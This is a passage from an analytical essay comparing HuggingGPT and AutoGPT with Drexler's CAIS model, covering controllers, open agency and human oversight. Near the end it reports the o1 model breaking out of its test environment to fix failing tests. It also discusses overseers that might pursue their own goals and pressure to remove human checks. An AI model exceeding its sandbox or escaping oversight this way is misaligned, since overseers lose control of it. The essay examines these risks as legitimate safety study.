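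The catalogue idea has had mixed results. Developers who connect tools to a commercial model now write a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, much as Liang and colleagues asked. Some of Chameleon's modules, such as web search, have become built-in features. Hugging Face's hub is already as large as the catalogue that Liang and colleagues imagined, but its poor descriptions would hamper a selector like the one they left out of their PowerPoint demonstration.

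## The view that this is the composition CAIS described

Liang and colleagues planned a search component for TaskMatrix.AI that would find suitable services in a catalogue of millions. Drexler had sketched something close to this in 2019. The similarity doesn't surprise people who see HuggingGPT and similar systems as a small version of CAIS. They think a system becomes general when a component matches each task to a service that can do it, and that this component is itself a service.

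Drexler's report doesn't support the objection that he pictured engineers connecting the services by hand and that a language model that connects them is therefore something new.

### Coordination in the 2019 report

In a section of the report titled "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems", Drexler drew an analogy with human organizations. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Different people learn these subjects in parallel, because little in one depends on the others, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Managing across them is a separate job that needs only some of what each specialist knows. Drexler expected AI systems to develop the same way. Putting the whole operation inside one opaque system, he argued, would recreate the division of labor where nobody could see it.

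Drexler's example from AI was a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks have the same design, and during training they came to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning without an engineer assigning their roles. This is a loose precedent for HuggingGPT, since the small networks are parts of one system and nobody can swap in a model from elsewhere. But Drexler was clearly comfortable with letting a learned component delegate the work.

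Other parts of the report come closer to describing this composition. Drexler mentioned a system that answers questions about images, using a parser to direct the assembly of smaller modules into a custom network for each question. VisProg and ViperGPT do much the same with generated programs. Drexler also expected neural networks to use ordinary software for physical models, image rendering and symbolic mathematics, as people do. He listed a general-purpose conversational interface for discussing AI tasks among the things a coordinated pool of AI resources would have to provide before most people would call it general, high-level AI.

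Drexler wrote in the CAIS report that his account applied equally to static and dynamic matching. He also described services that use other, narrower services to do their jobs. A controller fits this description well, because it serves the user and is a client of the captioning model. CAIS never required an engineer to make every match, so anyone who thinks HuggingGPT departs from CAIS would need to point to some other difference.

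### Matching by closeness

Drexler sketched a lookup for dynamic matching that works differently from HuggingGPT. Neural networks often represent a picture, a sentence or a product as a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and training puts the embeddings of similar things close together. Online shops were already using embeddings to match searches to products. Drexler suggested training embeddings for tasks and services together, so that each task would be close to the services able to do it.

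A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*, it is

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

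One request in the HuggingGPT paper is to count the zebras in some pictures. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each vector has three entries, for how much a job involves images, language and locating objects. The vector for the zebra task is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

| Service | Vector | Length | t · s | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 14 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
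| Captioning model | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 10 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |
| Sentiment model | (0, 5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 |

The system would send the task to the object detector. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of entries, and those entries rarely have such clear meanings. With that many entries, two unrelated vectors usually score close to 0, so even a moderate score suggests that two vectors are related.

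Drexler wanted the vectors to capture more than the type of task. They could also represent the kind of scene (urban, desert or Martian), the desired output, the acceptable delay, and whether the job was web browsing or safety-critical. Developers could add separate rules for anything that closeness between vectors captured badly. With measurements of how well each service performed each task, they could also train the embeddings so that closeness predicted performance.

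HuggingGPT selects models by task type, then by popularity, then by written description. A vector lookup could skip the popularity step, because it can search a whole library at once. Drexler cited a method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds, using a single processor. A rarely downloaded model that was excellent at math would still be considered, and an exaggerated model card wouldn't help a bad model. The difficulty is getting the measurements, because someone would have to run an enormous number of models on an enormous number of tasks. Written descriptions are often poor, but they already exist, and ChatGPT could use them without any training.

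A lookup might not have prevented the zebra mistake either. ChatGPT's plan called for text classification, and a search for a text classifier could easily return the same sentiment model. Closeness can determine which service gets a task, but something still has to break the request into tasks. Drexler expected high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones, but he didn't explain how they would write the plan. HuggingGPT writes it with a kind of language model he hadn't foreseen.

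The different matching method is only weak evidence against the view, because Drexler allowed for it. He used the space of tasks mainly as a way of thinking, and he wrote that it would remain valuable even if engineers found better matching methods. In his picture, services are tiles that cover regions of the space. A narrow service is a small tile, a broad one is a large tile, and a gap is a service nobody has built yet. HuggingGPT's models fit this picture easily, but so would ChatGPT working alone, as one very large tile, so it's hard to say what sort of system wouldn't fit.

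### What HuggingGPT would confirm

Drexler presented CAIS as both a description of how people develop AI and a prescription for how they should. He thought it fortunate that the two agreed, since people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that suits what they are already doing. He also forecast that services would spread until they covered practically every task at a superhuman level. HuggingGPT bears differently on the description, the prescription and the forecast.

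The system is a good example of what CAIS describes, in which AI development produces services and people combine them into larger ones. But one research system can't show how common this pattern is. Very few AI systems would fail to fit the description, and Drexler himself called the AI-services model "extraordinarily flexible". If almost any AI product would fit, one more that does adds little support for the model.

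HuggingGPT is better evidence for part of the forecast. It took models made by different people for different purposes and combined them on request, with no new training, though not reliably. In 2019 it wasn't obvious that a system could do this.

HuggingGPT lacks a service for making new services, which would make the collection comprehensive. In the CAIS report, a task that no existing service covers goes to a system that trains a new model on demand, which is slow and costly the first time. If that fails, the task goes to broader research systems that can search for new designs, training methods and data. With HuggingGPT, a person has to find a suitable model and add the new type of task.

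A defender could reply that the people who upload models to Hugging Face are the development service. This is reasonable, since Drexler started from human research and development. But it means that the whole hub, including its users, resembles CAIS, and HuggingGPT is only a way to access the hub.

HuggingGPT does not support CAIS's prescription, which rests on the claim that services are safer. Showing that they are safer requires evidence about whether people can inspect and limit the combined system, but Shen and colleagues measured whether requests succeeded.

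### Drexler's verdict in 2023

Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and concluded that its abstract model fit reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His comments on individual sections are more mixed.

In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and that it was hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge. Four years later he granted that language models had significantly, but in his view not decisively, weakened his argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states more bluntly that the report neglected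 foundation models and that they changed how specialization works.

He also predicted that protein design, image generation and robot control would keep using different kinds of networks and training. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models. These services would come to look to users like general agents that share human aims, but the way they were built would still make them easier to direct and monitor.

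This nearly describes a controller, but it deserves only modest credit as a forecast, because Drexler cited research from May 2023, when HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT were already public. The 2019 text is a fairer test. It describes the coordination and the conversational interface, but it contains no prediction that one language model would provide both.

Drexler later called the lookup by closeness a relatively "flat" arrangement and said that more stable patterns of delegation were nearer to how the technology was developing. He had worked out such a pattern in a separate proposal.

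### Open agency and role architectures

Drexler offered the "open agency" as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and then carries them out. It divides the work into roles:

- Generative models propose several different plans.
- Other models criticize and compare the plans.
- People choose a plan with the help of that advice.
- Task-focused agents carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules.
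- Independent monitors evaluate the results, which guide changes to the plan.

Drexler meant this pattern for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, and he thought a single agent was fine for driving a car or playing a board game. The pattern also works for small tasks such as booking travel, where an AI system can suggest several trips, the traveler picks one, and the system makes the reservations.

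HuggingGPT has few of these roles. ChatGPT writes one plan, no other model criticizes it, and the software runs it without asking the user. A critic that compared the plan with the request would have had a good chance of detecting the error in the conversation where the plan gave the image generator the original photo instead of the outline drawing. TaskMatrix.AI, as described, comes closer to CAIS because the user can edit its solution outline before anything runs.

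Drexler noted that an open agency is an arrangement of roles, and that one large model could fill any or all of them. He added this to prevent what he called a natural misconception. Chameleon already worked partly like this, since one language model powered many of the tools in its catalogue.

An open agency can do without specialists, which is a bigger change from 2019 than it may seem. The report's argument for composition relied heavily on specialists, citing the separate networks for recognizing faces, playing Go and translating languages. In an open agency, labor is still divided even if the same model fills every role, so the view avoids the objection that general models will replace the specialists. HuggingGPT also becomes a less interesting example, because its library of specialists no longer has much to do with whether it qualifies.

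Drexler took the idea further under the name "role architectures". Each use of a language model gets a role with set inputs and a limited range of actions, and normally starts with no memory of earlier tasks. Two roles may differ only in their prompts, so adding a second model to check the first takes only some extra computing time.

Drexler anticipated the question of why anyone would divide the work into roles if a single model could do everything. He replied that a model that capable could also help to design and fill the roles, so people might as well have the extra transparency. He also considered the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general methods in AI tend to beat elaborate ones that researchers design by hand. He thought the lesson applied to how people build and train models and had little bearing on how they organize the work afterwards, since even a universal model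 would need different prompts for different jobs.

Drexler's most useful point for classifying the controller is that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT takes in a request, writes a list of four steps and stops, much as a translation system stops after translating a sentence. The planning prompt includes the chat so far, so planning doesn't start entirely fresh each time. But Drexler allowed memory for focused tasks, preferably in a form that people can audit, and a chat log is among the easiest forms to audit. The planning step therefore looks like a service. Critics reply that connecting a planner to tools makes an agent, however briefly the planner runs.

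### The cost argument for specialists

Drexler hadn't given up on specialists, though. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, made an economic case for them. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters, *N*, times the amount of training text, *D*. The most efficient amount of text also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the cost *C* grows with the square of the model's size:

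C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, so C ∝ N².

A model one tenth the size therefore takes about a hundredth as much computing to train. The computing needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The hundred models would have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the single large one, and the ten thousand would have a hundred times as many. Each would also take less computing to run. The large models would remain as orchestrators, so that, in Drexler's phrase, "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

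The arithmetic is correct, but it probably overstates the benefit. Every small model that works with language needs grammar, common sense and some ability to follow instructions, and storing these ten thousand times uses up much of the extra capacity. Drexler said he was counting only computing costs, and he attributed the limited results so far to other costs. Few experts in fields such as cardiology or materials science can train a model, and choosing the right specialist model and passing it the right context took engineering skill. He expected AI assistants to help with both problems. That seems plausible, but the same progress also improves general models, which reduces the need for specialist models.

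*Orchestrating Intelligence* describes two systems that come closer to CAIS than HuggingGPT does. In Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, a language model coordinates 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain language or vision models, and an AI agent helped assemble the collection. NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses several agents to develop training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. This gives it a limited ability to create new services, which HuggingGPT lacks.

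Drexler's evidence that industry was moving the same way is much weaker. He wrote that major companies already used orchestrated systems in production, and supported this with a footnote that Claude had written from an AI-generated research report. He disclosed the footnote's origin and warned readers not to cite its details as facts.

Drexler went further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), writing that systems with many components had become dominant, that orchestration had become central, and that his framework had anticipated this. His footnote quotes a post from February 2024, nearly two years earlier, in which Berkeley AI Research made the weaker claim that such systems "increasingly" obtain the best results. Drexler was also assessing his own forecast, so the opinions of other researchers count for more here.

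### The patchwork argument

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold a similar view. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. They name CAIS as a precedent.

Their example is a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to find market news and company filings, a second to extract the figures from the filings, and a third to run code that analyzes trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. This is the same procedure of planning, delegating and merging that HuggingGPT follows, except that it uses agents instead of plain models.

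Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to push in this direction. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialized agents and for routers to direct work among them. Shared standards also help. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which the paper cites, give agents a common way to find and use one another's skills, whereas HuggingGPT's builders had to write their own connections.

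Tomašev and colleagues are much less reassured by this picture than Drexler was. He hoped that people would build collections of services deliberately and keep them under control. They worry most about a collection that becomes generally intelligent without anyone intending it, perhaps suddenly, when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not be clear when this has happened. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range to count as general. In 2023, HuggingGPT could do this for individual requests, such as the pose request, but its range was far too narrow to count as general.

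The financial report is an illustration that nobody ran as an experiment. It is less convincing than the pose request, where ChatGPT needed other models because it couldn't look at a photo. The three helpers for the report differ mostly in their tools, and one general model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all of their work.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Google DeepMind, cites Drexler for the idea that highly capable collectives could emerge from a market of AI services. But it describes specialization in today's collectives as "often superficial". The members are usually copies of a general model with different prompts, or general agents that divide the work among themselves, and the gains often come from working in parallel. The paper leaves open how far this will change.

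If current systems use one general model in several roles, they support Drexler's later proposals better than his 2019 report. The role architecture in those proposals allows one model to fill several roles. In the report, Drexler expected composition mainly because he thought specialists learn and work better, and copies of the same generalist give little evidence of that.

Dividing the work is also harder than these arguments make it sound. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) sets out an economic model in which some workers can code and others can write, but none can do both. A well-sorted team then has a range of abilities that no single member has, which the paper calls "mosaic intelligence". The paper also relays a warning from OpenAI researchers, who ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, that agents trained together easily fall into working separately and never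 learn to divide the labor. HuggingGPT avoids this difficulty by having one model assign all the work, which is also the main reason critics call the whole system an agent.

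## The view that a planning model turns the services into an agent

In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT decides what the tasks are, which models do them and how to describe the results, while models such as the pose detector and the captioning model make none of these decisions. Critics think that having one model make all the decisions brings back the agent that CAIS was meant to make optional. Drexler had complained that studies of superintelligence kept assuming a component that "plays the role of a mind", and a controller looks a lot like that component.

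Some critics who call the combined system an agent mean that it acts toward a goal. Others mean that it is the kind of agent that worried Bostrom, which pursues an open-ended goal. HuggingGPT is close to being an agent in the first sense but far from being one in the second. Most of the disagreement is over how easily the first kind of agent becomes the second.

### The controller as an executive

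One form of the argument draws on the psychological concept of "executive function", the ways a brain directs its own thinking, such as keeping a goal in mind, judging whether the last attempt worked, and noticing when it is stuck. With an ordinary chatbot, the user does all of this when she writes a prompt, reads the reply and decides whether to try again.

In the spring of 2023, programmers started giving these jobs to the language model. In AutoGPT, an open-source program, the user types a goal and the model breaks it into subgoals. For each subgoal, the model picks an action, such as a web search. The program then calls the model again to judge whether the action worked, and retries or moves on based on the answer. AutoGPT also saves text from earlier steps and searches it later, which gives it a crude memory.

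Some writers on AI safety grouped HuggingGPT with AutoGPT because each gave a language model something it lacked. AutoGPT added self-checking and memory, while HuggingGPT added ways to process images and sound. These writers expected the additions to strengthen one another. A system that checks its results can notice that a tool has failed and try a different one, and a system with a memory can start with the tool that worked last time. If the writers are right, a general agent could come from combining several modest improvements, even if nobody set out to build one.

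HuggingGPT alone only partly fits this view. ChatGPT divides up the work and assigns it, but it never checks whether a step succeeded so that it can try something else if the step failed. When its plan sent the wrong picture to the image generator, no later stage could send the right one.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, also describes the language model as the "executive centre" of a system that uses tools, but he gives a test that is easier to apply. His "Language Model Agent" can call a tool, then evaluate the result before taking its next step. HuggingGPT narrowly fails this test because when ChatGPT reads the results, the only step left is to write the answer. Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT pass because ChatGPT gets each tool's output before choosing the next call.

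This sets a low enough bar that Lazar counted the ordinary ChatGPT of early 2024 as a rudimentary agent, since it could browse the web and run code. His concern was partly about training. Developers had made chat models behave well by having people or other models rate their replies. This works well when a model only replies, but an agent also acts outside the chat, and he saw no guarantee that the same training would control those actions equally well.

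But Lazar also saw an advantage in having a language model do the planning. Many older worries about AI agents were based on a crude optimizer that would pursue its objective regardless of the consequences. A model that can handle moral concepts can understand an instruction to pursue a goal only if the consequences are acceptable, and to check with the user when unsure. Earlier AI systems couldn't understand such an instruction, though a language model may still not follow it reliably.

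### Why people might stop checking the plan

People were arguing about whether to build agents long before HuggingGPT. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work as a tool. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then shows that action to a person, whereas the agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it displays a route but does not drive the car.

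HuggingGPT's software runs ChatGPT's plan without asking the user, which makes the system an agent under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. It doesn't fit his description of an agent perfectly, because ChatGPT writes one plan and doesn't score alternatives. Adding a button for the user to approve the plan before it runs would make HuggingGPT a tool.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people won't keep the button that makes a system wait for their approval. The word "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure he describes comes mostly from users and buyers. They want the task done, and good advice on how to do it is only a substitute. Waiting for a person also slows the system down, and the delay matters more as machines get faster.

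Suppose, with invented numbers, that HuggingGPT's models take 30 seconds over a request and the user takes another 30 to check the plan. Removing the check makes the system twice as fast. If the models then become ten times faster, a request takes 33 seconds with the check and 3 seconds without it, so removing the check makes the system 11 times as fast. More generally, if people account for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most

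1 / h

times as fast. Gwern gives the example of automated trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, no improvement to the software will ever make the firm more than twice as fast, and its competitors may have no overseer.

A check is still worth the wait if it catches enough mistakes. HuggingGPT failed often enough that a quick look at the plan might well have saved time overall. Gwern expects this benefit to disappear as AI improves, citing chess. In tournaments where people and programs played as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

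Chess has clear rules and a clear winner, so people may be unusually easy to remove from it. Gwern allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking could slow the change elsewhere. Some of Drexler's readers argued that war creates similar pressure to remove people, because a side that waits for human approval may react too slowly. Drexler's answer to such arguments was that people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every step. He thought this worked well for basic AI research but admitted that automating applications that act on the world brings different risks.

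Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to examine next, how long to work on it and which outside resources to use. MM-REACT's controller could make such choices on a small scale, which is why it could recheck a suspicious muffin count and VisProg's couldn't.

He backs this up with a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer the question, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. AutoGPT evidently hadn't, since it often repeated itself or drifted from its goal.

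ChatGPT also poses a problem for the broader claim that intelligence depends on agency, because it got most of its knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without acting on anything. Those who favor tools can argue that a large predictive model supplies nearly all the intelligence and that making it an agent adds fairly little. GPT-3, however, persuaded Gwern that a tool might do dangerous planning of its own, because it had learned to imitate agents purely from predicting text.

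The economic argument seems to have held up better. *AGI isn't just a technology* endorses it, and the web page *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Connecting a controller to more tools also increases the damage a bad plan can do. HuggingGPT mostly produced text, pictures and sound, so a bad plan did little harm, but Liang and colleagues also wanted TaskMatrix.AI to control robots and household devices.

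### The overseer problem

Pressure to remove people doesn't explain why the remaining system would have goals of its own. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a possible explanation in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Even if every service is bounded and good at its job, he argued, a person or system, which he called the overseer, still has to combine the services for each new task. This requires planning ability and a broad understanding of the world.

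Training can keep many services short-sighted. A translation system scored on each text separately gets no reward for influencing what happens afterward. But an overseer that carries out and monitors a complicated plan may have to be scored over the whole plan, which could take months or years. If the overseer also developed a goal, it could use all those services to pursue that goal, including ones that are harmless by themselves.

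ChatGPT has a far smaller role than this in HuggingGPT. It had no special training for directing other models, and each planning task ends after a single reply. Ngo's argument applies better to later controllers that developers train on tasks with many steps. Even for those, a long task gives a system more opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, but the argument doesn't establish that the system will have one. Ngo wrote only that an overseer "may be dangerous".

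Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply by dividing the overseer into bounded services too, and Drexler's later proposal for an open agency does roughly that. The disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer can compete with an undivided one. Ngo doubted that it could, partly because of his experience writing the comments. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote essays.

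HuggingGPT has a simple version of this problem, since a detail missing from the caption never reaches the speech model. Losing a detail hardly matters in a picture description, but it could matter a great deal in a company's strategy.

Ngo expected developers to get around such losses by letting training determine what each module does and what passes between them. The modules might then work better but be much harder for people to understand. He thought CAIS depended on each service having a specific, known task. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and their combination would still be "unsafe in all the standard ways". Neither having separate parts nor having parts that correspond to those of a mind settles whether a system is safe, which weakens the comparison with executive function. HuggingGPT meets the requirement of specific,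 known tasks, because people chose each specialist's task type in advance.

Ngo and Drexler agreed on one danger. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company might remove the executive, merge the narrow systems into one that makes decisions and takes actions, and give it a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler considered this danger more relevant than other threats. The open-ended goal comes from the company's owners, so the danger doesn't depend on an overseer developing such a goal during training.

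### Whether copies of one model act as one agent

Drexler had another reason to expect a collection of services to behave unlike an agent: services can compete with each other and criticize each other's work, so the collection needn't have a single set of preferences. This gives little reassurance about HuggingGPT, in which one model makes every important choice and the specialist models can't criticize its decisions. One of Drexler's readers pointed out in 2023 that even if some collections lack a unified goal, a particular collection may still have one.

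By then many people expected general models to fill most of the roles in such systems, which raised the question of whether copies of one model are separate services or parts of a single agent. Readers of a 2023 post about updating CAIS argued over this. One side held that AI was already closer to a single agent than Drexler's report had led them to expect. They argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same training and mostly the same values, and that every copy changed when OpenAI upgraded the model. People who disagree usually have different memories and interests, and it was hard to see what would divide the copies in the same way.

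The other side replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service. It didn't plot or coordinate with its other copies, and its apparent values could change with the prompt. On this view, millions of copies of a model are no more a single mind than millions of copies of a word processor are. The lack of conflict among the copies also proved little, since hardly anybody had yet observed large groups of them working together.

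The first side conceded there was little agency to observe in 2023, but expected it to come from putting larger models in loops like AutoGPT's. It also expected companies to set more of a model's values through training and fewer through the prompt. Neither side persuaded the other, and they discussed making bets and checking back in two years.

Both sides were partly right, but sharing a model doesn't necessarily make the services a unified agent, because copies with different instructions can work against each other. One participant in a related discussion had found that when a user tricked GPT-4 into breaking its rules, a fresh session given only the output could spot the violation. This supports using one copy to check another, as Drexler suggested, but it is only one person's experience with one model, and a flaw from training could affect the checker too.

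Shared goals would matter most if the copies could also communicate over time. A model that keeps no memory between calls can't easily carry out a joint plan unless it can leave notes in shared files or on the web for another copy to find.

The dispute has little bearing on HuggingGPT's specialists. They come from many developers, and a model that turns photos into stick figures has no values to share with the others. The dispute is much more relevant to Chameleon, where a language model performs most of the steps under different prompts.

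### What Drexler allowed

CAIS allows agents in the weak sense, as Drexler's example of the self-driving car shows. A critic of CAIS therefore has to show not only that a controller directs other models toward a goal, but also that its goals are broad or its work has no clear end.

He thought well-chosen objectives would help keep agents bounded. If a task has limits in time and scope, and the system loses points for using extra resources or causing side effects, then gathering resources for some distant purpose counts as bad performance. This is a good answer to the claim that any capable planner will seek power, but it works only if developers include the limits, and an owner who wants to make as much money as possible may leave them out.

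Drexler's position was less reassuring in 2023 than in 2019. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also warned that language models, having learned to imitate so many kinds of people, could play the part of a dangerous agent whether or not that served any goal of their own. The same model could follow a limited task or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt. He added that competition among AI systems could favor agent-like behavior even if nobody intended it, and that this evolution could be fast.

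These concessions support the critics' view more than HuggingGPT does. If a general model can behave like an agent when prompted, the safety of a bounded service depends less on what the model can do and more on how people use it. Drexler still thought the services design was better, but he no longer had much reason to think agents would be hard to build.

### HuggingGPT and AutoGPT compared

*AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a spectrum. A chess program is near the low end because it can pursue only one kind of goal, and only through moves in a game. A system at the high end can pursue long-range goals and make new plans for reaching them. HuggingGPT and AutoGPT sit at different points on this spectrum, even though both use an OpenAI chat model as the controller.

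| Feature | HuggingGPT | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user, through a single request | The user, often in broad terms; the model adds subgoals |
| How long it runs | One pass through four stages | As many rounds as the goal seems to need |
| Whether it replans | No | Yes, after judging each result |
| What it remembers | The chat log, while planning | Saved text from earlier steps, which it can search |
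| When it stops | After the answer | When the model judges the goal complete, or someone interrupts it |

In both AutoGPT and HuggingGPT, a person supplies the goal and ChatGPT breaks it into smaller pieces, so the source of the goal separates the two systems less than the table might suggest. The breadth of the goal matters more. A user could tell AutoGPT to make money, a goal with no natural end, and it would start searching for ways to do it. HuggingGPT could only turn the request into tasks from its list of 24 types. It might generate some text about making money, and then it would stop.

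People who worry about AutoGPT can fairly point out that a user needn't be malicious to give it an open-ended goal such as getting rich. AutoGPT was unlikely to achieve that goal, because if a million people ask copies of the same model to make money, most of the copies will try the same few strategies and compete away the profit. But the attempt could still cause trouble for others, and a more capable system might have an advantage that its competitors lacked.

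How long a system runs matters because resources are only useful if there is time to use them. Once HuggingGPT has written its answer, it has no use for more computing power or access to somebody's account. A user might send it fifty requests for a long project, but the user keeps the project going. If another program sent the requests automatically, the long-term goal would belong to the combined system of that program and HuggingGPT.

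Lazar's definition requires replanning, which accounts for much of the practical difference between the systems. If a pose detector fails, a looping controller can try another one or ask the user for a better photo. The same ability can take it past a limit that people meant it to respect, because it may treat a restriction as one more obstacle to completing the task. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. HuggingGPT couldn't respond to a broken tool by doing something outside its plan.

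Still, replanning alone doesn't produce the kind of agent Bostrom described. MM-REACT meets Lazar's definition and can revise its plan when a muffin count looks wrong, but it stops once it has answered the question and has no use for power or self-preservation.

Memory makes long projects possible because the system can retain a goal after the prompt has filled up. HuggingGPT's chat log helps ChatGPT interpret references such as "that picture", but it doesn't contain an unfinished plan for ChatGPT to resume, as AutoGPT's saved text can. AutoGPT's method was crude in 2023, and the system often lost track of its task, which made it poor at long-range planning.

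The argument that a planning model creates a dangerous agent therefore depends on the system having an open-ended goal, enough time to pursue it and the ability to replan, plus some form of memory if the work outlasts a single prompt. HuggingGPT did not replan, had no open-ended goals and stopped working once it had answered, so it is a poor example for the critics. AutoGPT had these features, but in 2023 it was not capable enough to do much with them.

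A programmer could add those features to HuggingGPT without a new kind of model, by sending the results back to ChatGPT, asking whether the request was complete, and running another plan if it wasn't. A limit of three rounds would keep the system close to a service in Drexler's sense. It would be much closer to the agent he hoped people could do without if it had no limit and users could enter goals with no clear end.

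## The view that general models will replace the specialists, and the evidence

Defenders and critics of HuggingGPT both assume that a controller has specialist models to direct. In a 2023 post about updating CAIS, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a reason to doubt that this would last. Drexler's report contained little about general models, which a developer can train once and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. If one model could learn every task, developers would have little reason to build a separate service for each. On this view, HuggingGPT was a stopgap. ChatGPT needed a captioning model because it couldn't take in images, and it would no longer need one once it could.

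### One model, adapted many times

Barnett's impression of CAIS was that companies would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, starting with the cheapest. This approach was reasonable in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but it becomes very wasteful if each model needs roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to do its job adequately.

He illustrated this with invented costs. Suppose it takes $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for any one task. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For *n* tasks, the totals in billions of dollars are

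separate models: 1,000 × n

one adapted model: 999 + n

Automating the first task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating a hundred costs $100 trillion with separate models and about $1.1 trillion with a single adapted model. Nearly all of the adapted model's expense comes before the first task, so automation could spread through the remaining tasks in the economy quickly rather than over decades.

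Barnett still expected specialists to exist. A large general model is expensive to run, so a company would adapt it to a task and then shrink it as far as quality allowed. Translation might need only a fraction of the model's abilities, while a chief executive's job might need all of them. But these specialists would be modified copies of a few base models, made by the few firms that could afford to train them, and a flaw in a base model could appear in every specialist derived from it. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a forum comment from the debate over whether copies of one model form a single agent, is blunter about Drexler's modular world: "Instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models."

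Drexler drew a different lesson from the same development in 2023. He argued that a developer can turn a general model into a specialist with a little extra training, or just a prompt, and that the adapted version tends to be cheaper, more reliable and better at the task. A translation service built this way is still bounded, whatever model it came from. He conceded, though, that language models had weakened his argument from complexity.

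They disagree less than they first seem to. Barnett was right about how developers would build services that work with language, and he said his points were consistent with CAIS. But HuggingGPT's library consisted largely of models for images, video and sound. Experiments are needed to determine whether a general model can outline an object or judge a distance as well as a model built only for that task.

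### General models against vision specialists

Researchers have compared general and specialist models most thoroughly on detection (drawing a box around each object), segmentation (marking exactly which pixels belong to each object), and depth estimation (working out how far each part of the scene is from the camera).

In mid-2025 the specialists won all three. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested seven general models that could take in images but answered in text. To find a sheep, the researchers cut the photo into a grid, asked the model which squares contained part of a sheep, threw away the rest and repeated the process. GPT-4o scored 60.6 out of 100 on detection, against 91.3 for a specialist called Co-DETR. (A box counts as correct here if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.)

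GPT-4o did worse at estimating depth. Its estimates were within about 25% of the true distance for 46% of points, compared with 80% for the specialist MoGe and 38% for a model shown a blank image. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and MoGe came from the method, in which GPT-4o compared patches of the photo two at a time. Even perfect comparisons would have scored only 57%.

General models caught up quickly on some detection tests. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested models on photos of difficult driving conditions. Google's Gemini 3 beat two specialist detectors when the boxes drawn around objects could fit loosely, but fell just short of one of them, RT-DETRv4, when the boxes had to fit more tightly.

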